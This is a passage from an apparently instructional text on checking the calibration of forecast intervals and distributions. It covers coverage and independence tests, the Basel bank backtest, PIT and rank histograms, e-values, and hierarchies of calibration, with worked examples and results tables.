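The independence test does not use the nominal coverage, so intervals with a steady miss rate of 12% could pass it. Christoffersen tests conditional coverage by adding the independence statistic to Kupiec's. The sum here is 7.5 + 12.9, or about 20.5, and with two degrees of freedom its p-value is about 0.00004. The two can be added because the independence statistic compares the Markov process with a constant miss rate of 12%, and Kupiec's compares that constant rate with the nominal 5%.

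The independence test can detect a fault more often than the combined test. In an example from Campbell, the overall miss rate is a correct 5%, but the rate is 20% after a miss and 4.2% otherwise. With a year of daily data, the independence test detects this dependence 56% of the time and the combined test 50%, because the combined test also checks for an error in overall coverage, which is absent here.

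### Beyond the previous outcome

The Markov test detects only dependence between neighbouring outcomes. Suppose 100 transitions contain five misses, one every twentieth day. Their timing is perfectly predictable, but the overall miss rate is 5% and every miss is followed by a hit. The independence statistic is only about 0.5, with a p-value of 0.47.

Real series can have such cycles. In *Evaluating interval forecasts of high-frequency financial data*, Clements and Taylor (2003) examined intraday returns on futures for the FTSE 100, a British share index. They found Christoffersen's Markov approach inappropriate when volatility is periodic, and considered a modified version and a regression-based test.

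In a regression test, the analyst tries to predict misses from anything known at the forecast origin. Let Iₜ equal 1 if outcome t is a miss and 0 if not, and let πₜ be the probability of a miss. A simple version is

ln(πₜ/(1 − πₜ)) = b₀ + b₁Iₜ₋₁ + b₂wₜ,

where wₜ is the width of the current interval, or the forecast itself when the analyst is checking a single quantile. If the intervals have conditional coverage, b₁ and b₂ are zero and b₀ equals ln(α/(1 − α)). The analyst can add earlier misses, the time of day or the latest change in the series. Engle and Manganelli, in *CAViaR*, based their Dynamic Quantile test on the same requirement, that the probability of exceeding a quantile must be independent of all past information.

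Another approach uses the time between misses. If each outcome misses with probability α regardless of the past, the chance of a miss tomorrow is the same whether the last miss was ten days ago or a hundred. Christoffersen and Pelletier (2004), in *Backtesting Value-at-Risk*, tested for departures from this pattern. In one setting from their work, cited by Campbell, this duration test detects an inaccurate model 46% of the time, compared with 28% for the Markov test.

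Berkowitz, Christoffersen and Pelletier (2009), in *Evaluating Value-at-Risk Models with Desk-Level Data*, compared these methods on simulated profits that resembled those of four trading businesses at a large bank. The simulated bank used historical simulation with a 250-day window, which follows the long-run quantile reasonably well but responds slowly when volatility changes, so Kupiec's test performed poorly. A regression test adapted from Engle and Manganelli's performed best overall.

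Berkowitz and colleagues also found that the usual chi-squared cut-offs could be highly misleading for the 1% quantile in small samples, so they used simulation instead. If the forecasts are right, the misses are independent with a known probability, so the analyst can generate thousands of artificial series of hits and misses and calculate the statistic for each. The p-value is the share of all series, including the real one, whose statistic is at least as large as the real series' statistic. Ties are common because the data consist only of zeros and ones, and Berkowitz and colleagues broke them at random.

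They then tested the bank's actual 1% forecasts, with more than 600 days of data for each business, and concluded that the forecasts for three of the four were inaccurate. The evidence is strongest for a business that had one miss when about six were expected, and whose forecasts failed six tests. Another business's forecasts failed only a regression test that included information from the other three businesses, and a third's failed two tests. With up to nine tests for each business at a 10% significance level, one or two rejections could easily occur by chance.

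For the same reason, an analyst should choose the predictors for a regression before running the test. Even a carefully chosen regression can detect only the kinds of dependence it includes.

### Forecasts several steps ahead

Misses should be independent when forecasts are one step ahead, because the forecaster knows each outcome before issuing the next forecast. With longer horizons, the forecaster must issue new forecasts before learning the earlier outcomes, so one shock can make several forecasts miss even if the stated probabilities were exactly right. The same can happen in rolling-origin evaluation with short steps.

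In a random walk, the error of a five-step forecast is the sum of five independent shocks. Errors from neighbouring origins share four of these shocks, so their correlation is 0.8. The correlation falls to 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 for origins two, three and four steps apart, and to zero at five. More generally, correct forecasts h steps ahead can have dependent misses up to h − 1 origins apart. An analyst who applies Christoffersen's independence test to these misses may therefore reject correct forecasts.

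The overlap also affects the simple count. If rₖ is the correlation between misses k origins apart, the variance of the observed miss rate is

(α(1 − α)/n) × [1 + 2 Σ (1 − k/n)rₖ],

with the sum running from k = 1 to h − 1. For correct 90% intervals in the random walk, the correlations between misses are about 0.44, 0.23, 0.10 and 0.03. With 100 forecasts, the term in square brackets is about 2.6, so they contain about as much information on coverage as 39 independent forecasts. An analyst who ignores the overlap and rejects when coverage is more than 1.96 standard errors from 90% will reject correct forecasts about 22% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

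One remedy is to use the larger variance. The analyst can estimate the correlations from the series of misses, but the estimates are unreliable when the series is short. If a model produced the forecasts, the analyst can also simulate from it, with the same origins and horizons, to get the correlations it implies.

Another remedy is to split the forecasts into groups so that forecasts in the same group do not overlap. A five-step horizon requires five groups, with origins 1, 6, 11 and so on in the first, origins 2, 7, 12 and so on in the second, and so forth. Within a group, each outcome is known by the time of the next forecast, so correct forecasts again have independent misses and the ordinary tests apply. To keep the overall false-alarm rate at or below 5%, the analyst tests each group at the 1% level and rejects the forecasts if any group fails. This method needs no estimate of the correlations,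 but it splits 100 forecasts into five groups of 20, and tests on 20 intervals have little power.

Misses can also be dependent when forecasts cover many places or people at the same time, as with the fifty states in one election. *Validation of Default Probabilities*, a study of credit forecasts, includes an application where ignoring this correlation leads to rejecting forecasts that perform well. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* advises against formal calibration tests in most applied settings because forecasts are so often correlated. This advice is sensible for weekly forecasts that cover dozens of regions and several horizons, but too cautious for one-step forecasts of a single series, where correct forecasts produce independent misses.

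### The Basel backtest of bank risk models

Bank supervisors have used a coverage test since the 1990s. Banks must hold capital against trading losses, and international rules let them calculate the amount with their own risk models. A bank that understates its risk can hold less capital, so supervisors check its forecasts against its results. The Basle Committee on Banking Supervision's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) sets out the test. The bank forecasts the 1% quantile of each day's trading profit and counts the misses over the latest 250 trading days. A correct model should average 2.5 misses.

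The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision places models with up to four misses in a green zone, those with five to nine in a yellow zone (later called amber) and those with ten or more in a red zone. It rejected a single cut-off because none would both pass nearly all accurate models and fail nearly all inaccurate ones. The table gives the chance of each result if the misses are independent, calculated from the binomial probabilities in the Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*.

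| True coverage | Green (0–4 misses) | Amber (5–9) | Red (10 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% (correct) | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 98% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 97% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 96% | 2.7% | 42.8% | 54.5% |
| 95% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

A correct model therefore has a 10.8% chance of leaving the green zone in a given year, and about a 68% chance of doing so at least once in ten separate years. A model that misses twice as often as it should stays green 44% of the time. Such errors can affect how much capital a bank holds. A bank that reports its 3% quantile as its 1% quantile understates the potential loss by about a fifth if profits follow a normal distribution, and it has a 12.8% chance of staying green.

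The penalty is a larger multiplier on the bank's capital requirement. In the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Internal models approach*, the multiplier is 1.50 in the green zone, rises from 1.70 to 1.92 across the amber zone, and is 2.00 in the red zone. The increase from 1.50 to 1.70, about 13%, comes from a rough calculation. Five misses in 250 days imply 98% coverage, and under a normal distribution a bank would have to raise its risk estimate by about 13% to reach 99%.

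Individual trading desks face a looser test at two quantiles. A desk must stop using its own model for capital purposes if it has more than 12 misses at the 1% quantile or more than 30 at the 2.5% quantile in a year. Both limits are 4.8 times the expected number.

The backtest uses one-day forecasts, although in 1996 the capital requirement used a ten-day horizon. The Committee chose one day because a bank's positions change too much over ten days for a fair comparison. One-day forecasts also don't overlap. But a bank's profit on the day includes the results of trades made after the forecast. The later standard therefore requires a second count, based on the profit the bank would have made if it had kept the previous evening's positions, and uses the larger of the two. Using the larger count can only raise the chance of flagging a correct model.

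The test counts misses but ignores their timing. Campbell suggests that four misses in a row may be a worse sign than eight spread evenly over time, yet only the eight would raise the capital requirement. For a correct model, the probability of four consecutive misses at some point in 250 days is about one in 400,000. The 1996 document says that a sudden change in markets could by itself cause many misses, but it treats this as a reason for leniency, and only in extraordinary circumstances.

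Lopez (1998), in *Methods for Evaluating Value-at-Risk Estimates*, measured how often tests on 250 days of returns would catch models that handle volatility badly. He simulated returns with changing volatility and applied Kupiec's test and Christoffersen's conditional coverage test, which adds a test of independence, both with a false-alarm rate of 5%. Kupiec's test rejected a model with the right average variance but constant volatility in 21% of simulations, and Christoffersen's rejected it in 25%. For historical simulation, the rejection rates were 23% and 33%. Christoffersen's test caught more of the wrong models, but both tests still missed them in most simulations.

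Longer records have produced clearer results. *Spectral backtests of forecast distributions with application to risk management* (Gordy and McNeil, 2018) reviews studies of banks' own forecasts. In one, Canadian banks had two misses in 7,354 daily forecasts between 1999 and 2005, when about 74 were expected. The Basel test does not penalise forecasts for being too cautious, so they always stay in its green zone. Another study followed five large US banks from 2001 to 2014. All five banks' forecasts were too cautious before and after the financial crisis and not cautious enough during it. At four of the banks, the misses during the crisis were not independent.

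## What does the whole predictive distribution reveal that one interval does not?

An interval can have the right coverage while the rest of the predictive distribution is wrong. Suppose an analyst issues normal forecasts with the correct mean and variance, but the outcomes follow a Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails. The 95% intervals will contain 94.7% of the outcomes, so checking their coverage will reveal almost no error. But the 50% intervals will contain 58%, and the 99% intervals will miss about twice as often as they should.

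### PIT values

The *PIT value* of an outcome y is z = F(y), the predicted probability of an outcome no larger than y. On day 1 of the temperature example, the predictive distribution had a median of 14°C and a standard deviation of 2°C. The outcome, 15.1°C, was 0.55 standard deviations above the median, which gives a PIT value of 0.71. The PIT values for the ten days are 0.71, 0.15, 0.93, 0.39, 0.64, 0.84, 0.05, 0.67, 0.85 and 0.95. An outcome falls inside the central 80% interval when its PIT value is between 0.1 and 0.9, and we can check any other interval or quantile in the same way.

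If the forecast is right, the PIT value is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. For a continuous F with an inverse, and any u between 0 and 1,

P(F(Y) ≤ u) = P(Y ≤ F⁻¹(u)) = F(F⁻¹(u)) = u.

The first step applies F⁻¹ to both sides of the inequality, and the second uses the assumption that Y has distribution F. The result does not depend on the shape of F, so an analyst can pool PIT values from forecasts with different centres, widths and units.

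Diebold, Gunther and Tay (1998), in *Evaluating Density Forecasts with Applications to Financial Risk Management*, proved a stronger result for one-step-ahead forecasts. If each predictive distribution is correct given all earlier outcomes, the PIT values are independent as well as uniform. They are independent because each value is uniform whatever the earlier outcomes were, so earlier values don't help predict it.

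They also explained why a user should want the whole distribution to be right. Suppose the true distribution has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. One forecast has the right mean but a standard deviation of 2, and another has the right standard deviation but a mean of 1. A user who needs the mean will prefer the first forecast, and a user who needs the average squared value will prefer the second. No ranking of two wrong forecasts suits every user, but every user does at least as well on average with the correct forecast.

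### Reading the histogram

The usual display is a histogram of the PIT values, which should be roughly flat. The table shows the share of outcomes in each tenth of the PIT range for three faulty normal forecasts.

| PIT value | True standard deviation 1.5 times the forecast's | Forecast standard deviation 1.5 times the true one | Forecast centred half a standard deviation too high |
|---|---|---|---|
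| 0.0–0.1 | 19.6% | 2.7% | 21.7% |
| 0.1–0.2 | 9.1% | 7.6% | 14.9% |
| 0.2–0.3 | 7.6% | 11.2% | 12.4% |
| 0.3–0.4 | 7.0% | 13.6% | 10.7% |
| 0.4–0.5 | 6.7% | 14.8% | 9.4% |
| 0.5–0.6 | 6.7% | 14.8% | 8.3% |
| 0.6–0.7 | 7.0% | 13.6% | 7.3% |
| 0.7–0.8 | 7.6% | 11.2% | 6.3% |
| 0.8–0.9 | 9.1% | 7.6% | 5.2% |
| 0.9–1.0 | 19.6% | 2.7% | 3.7% |

Forecasts that are too narrow give a U-shaped histogram. If the true standard deviation is 1.5 times the forecast's, the forecast's 0.1 quantile lies only 1.28/1.5, or 0.85, true standard deviations below the centre. A normal outcome falls below that point 19.6% of the time, so each outer tenth receives about twice its share. Forecasts that are too wide give a hump, and forecasts that are too high give a downward slope, because most outcomes fall in their lower half. Other faults can produce the same shapes.

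Diebold and colleagues tried the method on 8,000 simulated values that resembled daily financial returns. The values came from a GARCH model with Student's t noise. In a GARCH model, each day's variance depends on the previous day's variance and squared return. They fitted models to the first 4,000 values and forecast the rest one step ahead. Besides examining the histogram, they checked the PIT values, and powers of their deviations from the mean, for *autocorrelation*, the correlation between a series and its own earlier values.

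| Forecast for each day | Histogram | Autocorrelation of squared deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard normal | Too many values in the middle and at both ends | Strong |
| Overall distribution of the first 4,000 values | Almost flat | Clear |
| GARCH with normal noise | Slight excess in the middle and at both ends | None evident |
| GARCH with Student's t noise (correct) | Flat | None evident |

The forecast based on the overall distribution had the same fault as a constant-width interval. The histogram alone could not show this. The PIT values clustered near 0 and 1 in volatile periods and near 0.5 in calm ones. Their average hardly changed, so the fault appeared in the squared deviations.

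Diebold and colleagues then applied the method to daily returns on the S&P 500, a US share index. They fitted models to 4,133 days to the end of 1978 and tested them on 4,298 days from 1979 to 1995. The standard normal forecast again produced an excess in the middle and at both ends, and strong autocorrelation in the squared deviations. A GARCH model with normal noise removed the autocorrelation but left a slight excess, which Student's t noise reduced a little further.

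### How many bins?

With 4,000 calibrated, independent forecasts and 20 bins, each bin should hold about 200 PIT values, and 95% of the time it will hold between about 173 and 227. With only 50 such forecasts, each bin should hold 2.5, and on average one or two will be empty. Too few bins can also mislead. A two-bin histogram would look flat for both forecasts with the wrong standard deviation, because half the outcomes still fall below the median.

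*On the number of bins in a rank histogram* (Heinrich, 2020) proposes choosing the number of bins so that judging the histogram by eye agrees as closely as possible with a formal test. This often leads to fewer bins than usual, especially for small samples.

Chance also affects numerical summaries of the histogram. Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen describe the *reliability index*, which adds up the absolute differences between each bin's share and its expected share. With 100 forecasts and ten bins, perfectly calibrated forecasts have an average index of about 0.24, so that is the baseline for comparison rather than zero.

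### Ensembles and counts

Weather services often issue an *ensemble*, a set of forecasts made by running a model repeatedly with slightly different starting conditions. The analyst ranks the outcome among the ensemble members. If the members are 11, 13, 14 and 17°C and the outcome is 15°C, the outcome ranks fourth of the five values. If the outcome and the m members are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, the outcome is equally likely to have any of the m + 1 ranks. It should therefore fall outside the range of a 50-member ensemble 2/51, or 3.9%, of the time.

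A *rank histogram* shows how often each rank occurs, and analysts read its shape like that of a PIT histogram. It has the same limitation. *Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts* warns that an unreliable ensemble can also produce a flat histogram.

Rank histograms for rainfall forecasts need a rule for ties. On a dry day, all 20 members of an ensemble may predict exactly zero, and always giving the outcome rank 1 would create a false slope. *IRENE* (2026), a paper on short-range rain forecasts for Italy, breaks ties at random, so the outcome would be equally likely to receive any rank from 1 to 21. The paper also computes a separate histogram for each horizon to track how calibration changes as the forecasts reach further ahead.

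Counts raise a similar problem, because F jumps at each whole number and F(Y) can take only certain values. The remedy is to draw a random number V uniformly between 0 and 1 and use

z = F(y − 1) + V[F(y) − F(y − 1)].

For a Poisson forecast with a mean of 2, F(1) is 0.406 and F(2) is 0.677, so an outcome of 2 receives a random value between 0.406 and 0.677. If the forecast is right, that outcome has probability 0.271, which is the length of the interval. The same is true of every other count, so the randomised values are uniform. For a histogram, the analyst can avoid the random draw by spreading each outcome's weight evenly over its interval.

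### Formal tests

The *Kolmogorov–Smirnov test* compares the share of PIT values at or below each number r with r, and uses the largest gap. For a large number n of independent values, this gap exceeds 1.36/√n about 5% of the time if the forecasts are right. In the temperature example, three of the ten values are below 0.64, compared with an expected 6.4, so the largest gap is 0.34 and occurs just below r = 0.64. The exact 5% threshold for ten values is about 0.41, so the test does not reject the forecasts.

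The test detects a shift better than a wrong width. In the table above, the forecast that is too high produces an expected gap of up to 0.20, but the one that is too narrow produces a gap of only 0.10. With 100 forecasts, the threshold is 0.136, so the test will often pass a forecast whose intervals miss far too many outcomes. Counting the outcomes in the two outer tenths would work much better, because about 39 would land there instead of the expected 20, an excess of almost five standard deviations.

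*Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) applies the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to *folded* PIT values, |2z − 1|, which are also uniform if the forecasts are right. This tests the coverage of all central intervals at once. Folding combines the excess at the two ends, which raises the gap for the narrow forecast from 0.10 to 0.19. But any check of central intervals alone can fail to detect a bias, and folding lowers the gap for the forecast that is too high from 0.20 to 0.06.

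The analyst can check PIT values for dependence by calculating their autocorrelations, since uniformity tests are not designed to detect it. For n independent values, each autocorrelation should lie within about 2/√n of zero 95% of the time. *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (2026) uses the Ljung–Box test, which combines the autocorrelations at several lags. It also uses Berkowitz's test, which converts each PIT value to the matching standard normal quantile, then jointly checks that the converted values have mean 0, variance 1 and no correlation between consecutive values.

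At longer horizons, correct forecasts can have dependent PIT values. Diebold and colleagues suggested testing non-overlapping sub-series separately, the same remedy as for dependent misses.

### When the forecaster estimated the parameters

The standard thresholds assume that the forecaster did not use the test data. If an analyst computes PIT values for the same data used to fit a normal distribution's mean and variance, the fitting makes the values more uniform. The correct 5% threshold then falls from 1.36/√n to about 0.89/√n, and a test using the usual threshold will almost never reject uniformity.

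Estimation error has the opposite effect when the observations are withheld. Suppose outcomes are independent and normal with known variance. An analyst estimates the mean from 100 observations and uses the estimate to forecast the next 100. An error in the estimate shifts all 100 forecasts in the same direction. A 5% test of whether the forecast errors average zero will reject about 17% of the time if it ignores the estimation error.

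Whether those extra rejections are false alarms depends on the hypothesis. They are false alarms if the hypothesis is that the data follow a normal distribution with some constant mean, and the test then needs a larger threshold. Corradi and Swanson obtain such thresholds with a bootstrap, which repeats the estimation on many resampled series. If the hypothesis is instead that the issued forecasts were right, the rejections are justified, because the forecasts were off-centre.

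Rossi and Sekhposyan (2016), in *Alternative Tests for Correct Specification of Conditional Predictive Densities*, test the forecasts as issued. Their hypothesis covers the model, the estimation method and the number of observations used for fitting, so tests of one-step forecasts need no correction for estimation error. The same model can fail when fitted to 40 observations and pass when fitted to 200. This approach suits most checks on published forecasts because users rely on the numbers issued and often cannot find out how the forecaster produced them.

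Rossi and Sekhposyan applied their test to the Survey of Professional Forecasters for 1981 to 2011. It rejected the inflation forecasts for both the current and the next year, but the output growth forecasts only for the current year. Inflation stayed inside the 90% prediction intervals throughout, yet it fell below the centre of the next-year forecasts too often. The test no longer rejected the next-year inflation forecasts after they corrected the average error of 0.69 percentage points, but they could calculate this correction only with hindsight. The test assumed independent PIT values, although several quarterly surveys forecast the same calendar-year figure, so the rejections are weaker evidence than they appear.

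Judging each histogram bar against its own 95% range led to a rejection for next-year output growth as well, most likely because it means running many separate tests.

### Why repeated looks need a different test

Ordinary p-values are calculated for a sample size fixed in advance. But a weather service or central bank examines its forecasts as outcomes arrive, and may stop when the forecasts look bad. If an analyst repeats a simple test of an average at the 5% level five times, at equally spaced points as the data accumulate, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14%. With ten tests, it is about 19%. An analyst who keeps testing indefinitely is certain to reject correct forecasts eventually.

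*E-values* avoid this problem. An e-value is a non-negative statistic whose expected value is at most 1 if the hypothesis is true. It can be thought of as the payout on a one-dollar bet against the hypothesis. Suppose an analyst suspects that forecasts are too narrow. For each forecast, the bet multiplies the analyst's capital by 2 if the PIT value is below 0.1 or above 0.9, and by 0.75 otherwise. The bet is fair if the forecasts are calibrated, because the expected multiplier is then 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 1.

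The analyst starts with one dollar and stakes all the capital each time. By *Ville's inequality*, if the forecasts are calibrated, the probability that the capital ever reaches 1/α is at most α. If it were higher, the analyst could stop at 1/α and profit on average from fair bets. Rejecting calibration when the capital reaches 100 therefore keeps the false-alarm probability at or below 1%, however often the analyst checks. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) uses this bound for model monitoring that has no fixed end date. If the true standard deviation is 1.5 times the forecast one, the capital from the bet above typically reaches 100 after about 47 forecasts.

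An analyst usually does not know in advance which fault a forecast has. *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) therefore uses past PIT values to choose the next bet. One version fits a beta distribution, whose density between 0 and 1 can be flat, sloping, humped or U-shaped. The bet's multiplier is the height of the fitted density at the next outcome's PIT value. Any density on this range has an average height of 1, so the bet is fair if the analyst fixes the density before seeing the outcome.

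Arnold and colleagues compared this method with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on 360 simulated forecasts. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test was better at detecting bias, and the e-values were better at detecting a wrong width. The e-values did well only when the analyst could stop as soon as the capital crossed the threshold. Using only the final capital led to fewer rejections than using the ordinary tests.

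Real wind-speed forecasts for Schwerin, in Germany, were biased throughout the test period, yet the histogram for the whole period was nearly flat and the final betting capital was close to zero. The capital had exceeded 10 million at the end of 2011. The direction of the bias then reversed, so the opposite biases cancelled in the histogram and the bets began to lose.

### Inflation forecasts, 1986–2025

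In *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts*, Grob, Daniele and Ziegel (2026) applied the method to consumer-price inflation in the United States, the euro area and Switzerland. They fitted nine models to the first 40% of each record, then re-estimated them every month on an expanding window and forecast inflation 1, 3, 6 and 12 months ahead. At the one-month horizon, they had about 470 forecasts for the United States, 305 for Switzerland and 175 for the euro area. They treated an e-value of about 100 as a clear rejection and also ran a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on each full set of PIT values.

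The table shows one-month results for five models. The autoregressive model predicts the change in inflation from the previous change, and the no-change model centres its forecast on the latest value. The Bayesian vector autoregression (with a Minnesota prior) and the dynamic factor model use about 20 economic series. The random forest is a machine-learning method.

| Model | US: p-value | US: highest e-value | Euro area: p-value | Euro area: highest e-value |
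|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | 0.26 | 18,200 | 0.52 | 200 |
| No-change | 0.16 | 1,870 | 0.66 | 1,210 |
| Bayesian vector autoregression | 0.38 | 2 × 10²² | 0.21 | 1 × 10¹⁵ |
| Dynamic factor | 0.097 | 97,000 | 0.82 | 2 × 10⁷ |
| Random forest | below 0.001 | 5 × 10¹⁴ | 0.004 | 113 |

(For the US dynamic factor model, the study's discussion gives a p-value of 0.97 instead of the 0.097 in its table. Neither would reject at the 5% level.)

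The e-values also show when the forecasts failed. Evidence against the Bayesian model rose sharply during the 2008–2009 financial crisis in the United States and the 2021–2022 inflation surge in the euro area, when its predictive distributions were too narrow. The dynamic factor model looked calibrated in the euro area until late 2022. In the United States, its forecasts were too wide in the 1990s and too narrow in the early 2000s. Its e-value fell during the later period because the method was still testing for forecasts that were too wide.

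Grob and colleagues conclude that simple models often produced the most trustworthy estimates of uncertainty. This is true only by comparison, because the e-values of the autoregressive and no-change models both passed 100 in the United States and the euro area. At the one-month horizon, they stayed well below 100 only in Switzerland, where the highest were 1.4 and 2.1.

Grob and colleagues attribute the disagreement between the two tests largely to timing, since a test on the full sample can average out a temporary failure. But the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is also poor at detecting forecasts that are too narrow, which was the Bayesian model's main fault. A full-sample test more sensitive to the tails might have detected this fault too, though only once all the observations were in.

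The e-values can also miss an obvious fault. Another model used the latest 20 inflation figures as an ensemble. If it were calibrated, about 9.5% of outcomes would receive the lowest or highest rank, meaning that they fell outside the ensemble's range. In the euro area, 46% of one-month outcomes did. A simple count would have revealed the problem, but the e-value never rose above 1. Inflation tends to stay near one end of its recent range for months and then move to the other, so bets based on past ranks may have lost most of their capital at an early reversal.

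Longer horizons make detection harder. For forecasts twelve months ahead, Grob and colleagues split the PIT values into twelve non-overlapping sub-series and bet on each separately. In the euro-area record, each sub-series has only about 14 forecasts. Ville's inequality no longer applies directly to the combined capital, so the test averages the highest capital reached so far in each sub-series. For a 1% false-alarm rate, this average must reach about 675 instead of 100.

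## Can a forecaster pass these tests and still be poor?

A flat PIT histogram and correct coverage don't guarantee a good forecast, because errors made on different occasions can cancel. Gneiting and colleagues demonstrated this with a simulation. Write N(a, b) for a normal distribution with mean a and variance b. On each of 10,000 occasions, nature draws a number m from N(0, 1) and then draws the outcome from N(m, 1). In weather forecasting, m would be the current state of the atmosphere. Four forecasters predict the outcome:

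- The *ideal* forecaster knows m and issues N(m, 1).
- The *climatological* forecaster ignores m and always issues N(0, 2).
- The *unfocused* forecaster knows m, but issues an equal mixture of N(m, 1) and the same distribution shifted by 1, up or down at random.
- *Hamill's* forecaster, named after a meteorologist who devised such an example, passes each task at random to one of three students. They all know m, but one forecasts 0.5 too high, one forecasts 0.5 too low, and the third uses a standard deviation of 1.3 instead of 1.

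All four PIT histograms were essentially flat, and the intervals had nearly the right coverage.

| Forecaster | Coverage of 50% intervals | Coverage of 90% intervals | Average width of 90% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 51.2% | 90.0% | 3.29 |
| Climatological | 51.3% | 90.7% | 4.65 |
| Unfocused | 50.1% | 90.1% | 3.68 |
| Hamill's | 50.9% | 89.5% | 3.62 |

Testing the PIT values for autocorrelation would not help either. The occasions are independent, so all four sets of PIT values are too.

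### How the errors cancel

The outcome is the sum of m and independent noise, each distributed N(0, 1), so its overall distribution is N(0, 2). The climatological forecaster issues that distribution every time, so its PIT values are uniform across all values of m combined, but not for each value separately. When m is 1, half the outcomes lie above the forecast's 0.76 quantile, and when m is −1, half lie below its 0.24 quantile.

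Hamill's forecaster passes because the three students' faults offset one another. Outcomes fall below the 0.1 quantile 21.7% of the time for the student who forecasts too high, 3.7% for the one who forecasts too low and 4.8% for the one whose distributions are too wide, which averages to 10.1%. Gneiting and colleagues showed that the share of this forecaster's PIT values at or below any level differs from that level by at most 0.0032. The 5% threshold of the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, 1.36/√n, stays above 0.0032 until there are about 180,000 forecasts.

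For the unfocused forecaster, the cancellation is exact. If the predicted p-quantile is m + q when the shift is upward, it is m + q − 1 when the shift is downward. Outcomes fall below these two quantiles with probabilities Φ(q) and Φ(q − 1), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The average of these probabilities is p, because the upward-shifted forecast is an equal mixture whose distribution function at m + q is that same average.

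Another simple check catches two of the three poor forecasters. A forecast has *marginal calibration* if the average of all the predictive distributions matches the overall distribution of the outcomes. The outcomes have variance 2, but the average distribution has variance 2.5 for the unfocused forecaster and 2.4 for Hamill's. The climatological forecaster also passes this check.

### Sharpness subject to calibration

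The widths in the table distinguish forecasters that calibration cannot, which is why Gneiting and colleagues recommend maximising sharpness subject to calibration. They applied this rule to 5,136 two-hour-ahead forecasts of wind speed at the Stateline wind energy centre in the north-western United States. The persistence method adds recent forecast errors to the latest wind speed. The autoregressive method fits a time-series model to the site's own record, and the regime-switching method also uses measurements from two nearby towers.

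| Method | Coverage of 90% intervals | Average width (m/s) | PIT histogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 89.2% | 7.51 | Flat |
| Autoregressive | 90.4% | 6.55 | Humped |
| Regime-switching | 88.4% | 5.31 | Flat |

Gneiting and colleagues ranked the regime-switching method first, which seems right for anyone who has to plan around wind power. But its coverage was 1.6 percentage points too low, which is too much to attribute to chance with so many forecasts. A strict reading of the "subject to calibration" rule would have excluded it. The rule does not specify how much miscalibration a user should accept in return for a narrower interval.

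If calibration requires only uniform PIT values, a forecaster can be sharper than the ideal one, who issues the true distributions. Suppose outcomes always have mean 0, with a standard deviation of 1 on volatile days and 0.25 on calm days, and both kinds of day are equally common. On volatile days, a forecaster issues an equal mixture of two normal distributions with mean 0 and standard deviations of 1 and 0.5. On calm days, the forecaster issues the same mixture at half the width. The PIT values are exactly uniform, and the average predictive variance is 0.39, compared with 0.53 for the ideal forecaster. But the forecasts are too narrow on volatile days and too wide on calm ones. Gneiting and colleagues, who gave a general form of this example, concluded that the rule of preferring the sharpest calibrated forecaster needs a stronger notion of calibration.

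### Stronger notions of calibration

Resin, Yang and Gneiting (2026), in *Hierarchies of Calibration*, set out many such notions and worked out which ones imply which. For continuous outcomes and forecasts, three of them form a chain, from weakest to strongest:

1. *Calibration on average*: over all forecasts, a share α of outcomes falls at or below the predicted α-quantile, for every α. This is the same as having uniform PIT values.
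2. *Quantile calibration*: the same is true among forecasts that share a predicted α-quantile. On days with a predicted 0.9 quantile of 16.6°C, for example, 90% of temperatures are at or below 16.6°C.
3. *Auto-calibration*: among occasions with the same predictive distribution, the outcomes follow that distribution.

Auto-calibration implies quantile calibration, which implies calibration on average, because a property that holds within every group also holds when the groups are pooled. The second implication can fail for discrete outcomes. The reverse implications do not hold. The unfocused forecaster is calibrated on average but lacks quantile calibration. Resin and colleagues construct a forecast that has quantile calibration but not auto-calibration. One of its six versions gives 20% to each of two outcomes whose true probabilities are 30% and 10%.

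Auto-calibration implies marginal calibration, but calibration on average does not. A forecast can be calibrated both marginally and on average and still be wrong. Gneiting and Resin (2021), in *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation*, give an example with three equally common forecasts. Each divides its probability among three adjoining intervals of equal length and spreads it evenly within each interval.

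| Forecast probabilities (low, middle, high) | True probabilities |
|---|---|
| 50%, 25%, 25% | 50%, 10%, 40% |
| 25%, 50%, 25% | 10%, 80%, 10% |
| 25%, 25%, 50% | 40%, 10%, 50% |

Every row is wrong, yet the PIT values are uniform, and the forecast and true probabilities both average one third for each interval.

Auto-calibration closes the loophole in the sharpness rule, because no auto-calibrated forecaster can have a smaller average variance than the ideal one. Auto-calibration means that outcomes follow each distribution whenever the forecaster issues it, so the predictive variance is the true variance of the outcomes given that forecast. Learning more about an occasion can only reduce this variance on average. But a forecaster can be auto-calibrated and know very little. The climatological forecaster, for example, always issues the same distribution, and the outcomes follow it. Christoffersen's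 conditional coverage is more demanding here, because it conditions on everything known at the forecast origin and not just on the forecast.

The stronger notions need more data because the analyst has to compare outcomes within groups of similar forecasts. With 1,000 independent forecasts, the measured coverage of correct 90% intervals has a standard error of about 1 percentage point. If the analyst sorts normal forecasts into ten groups by mean and splits each into ten by standard deviation, each of the 100 groups has ten outcomes on average, and the standard error within a group is nearly 10 points. When every predictive distribution is different, each has only one outcome, and the analyst must assume that similar forecasts have similar errors. Resin and colleagues consider auto-calibration very difficult, if not impossible, to check for real-valued outcomes. For events that either happen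 or don't, uniform PIT values (randomised as for counts) guarantee auto-calibration, and the analyst can check it by comparing each stated probability with the observed frequency.

### Using rival forecasts as a check

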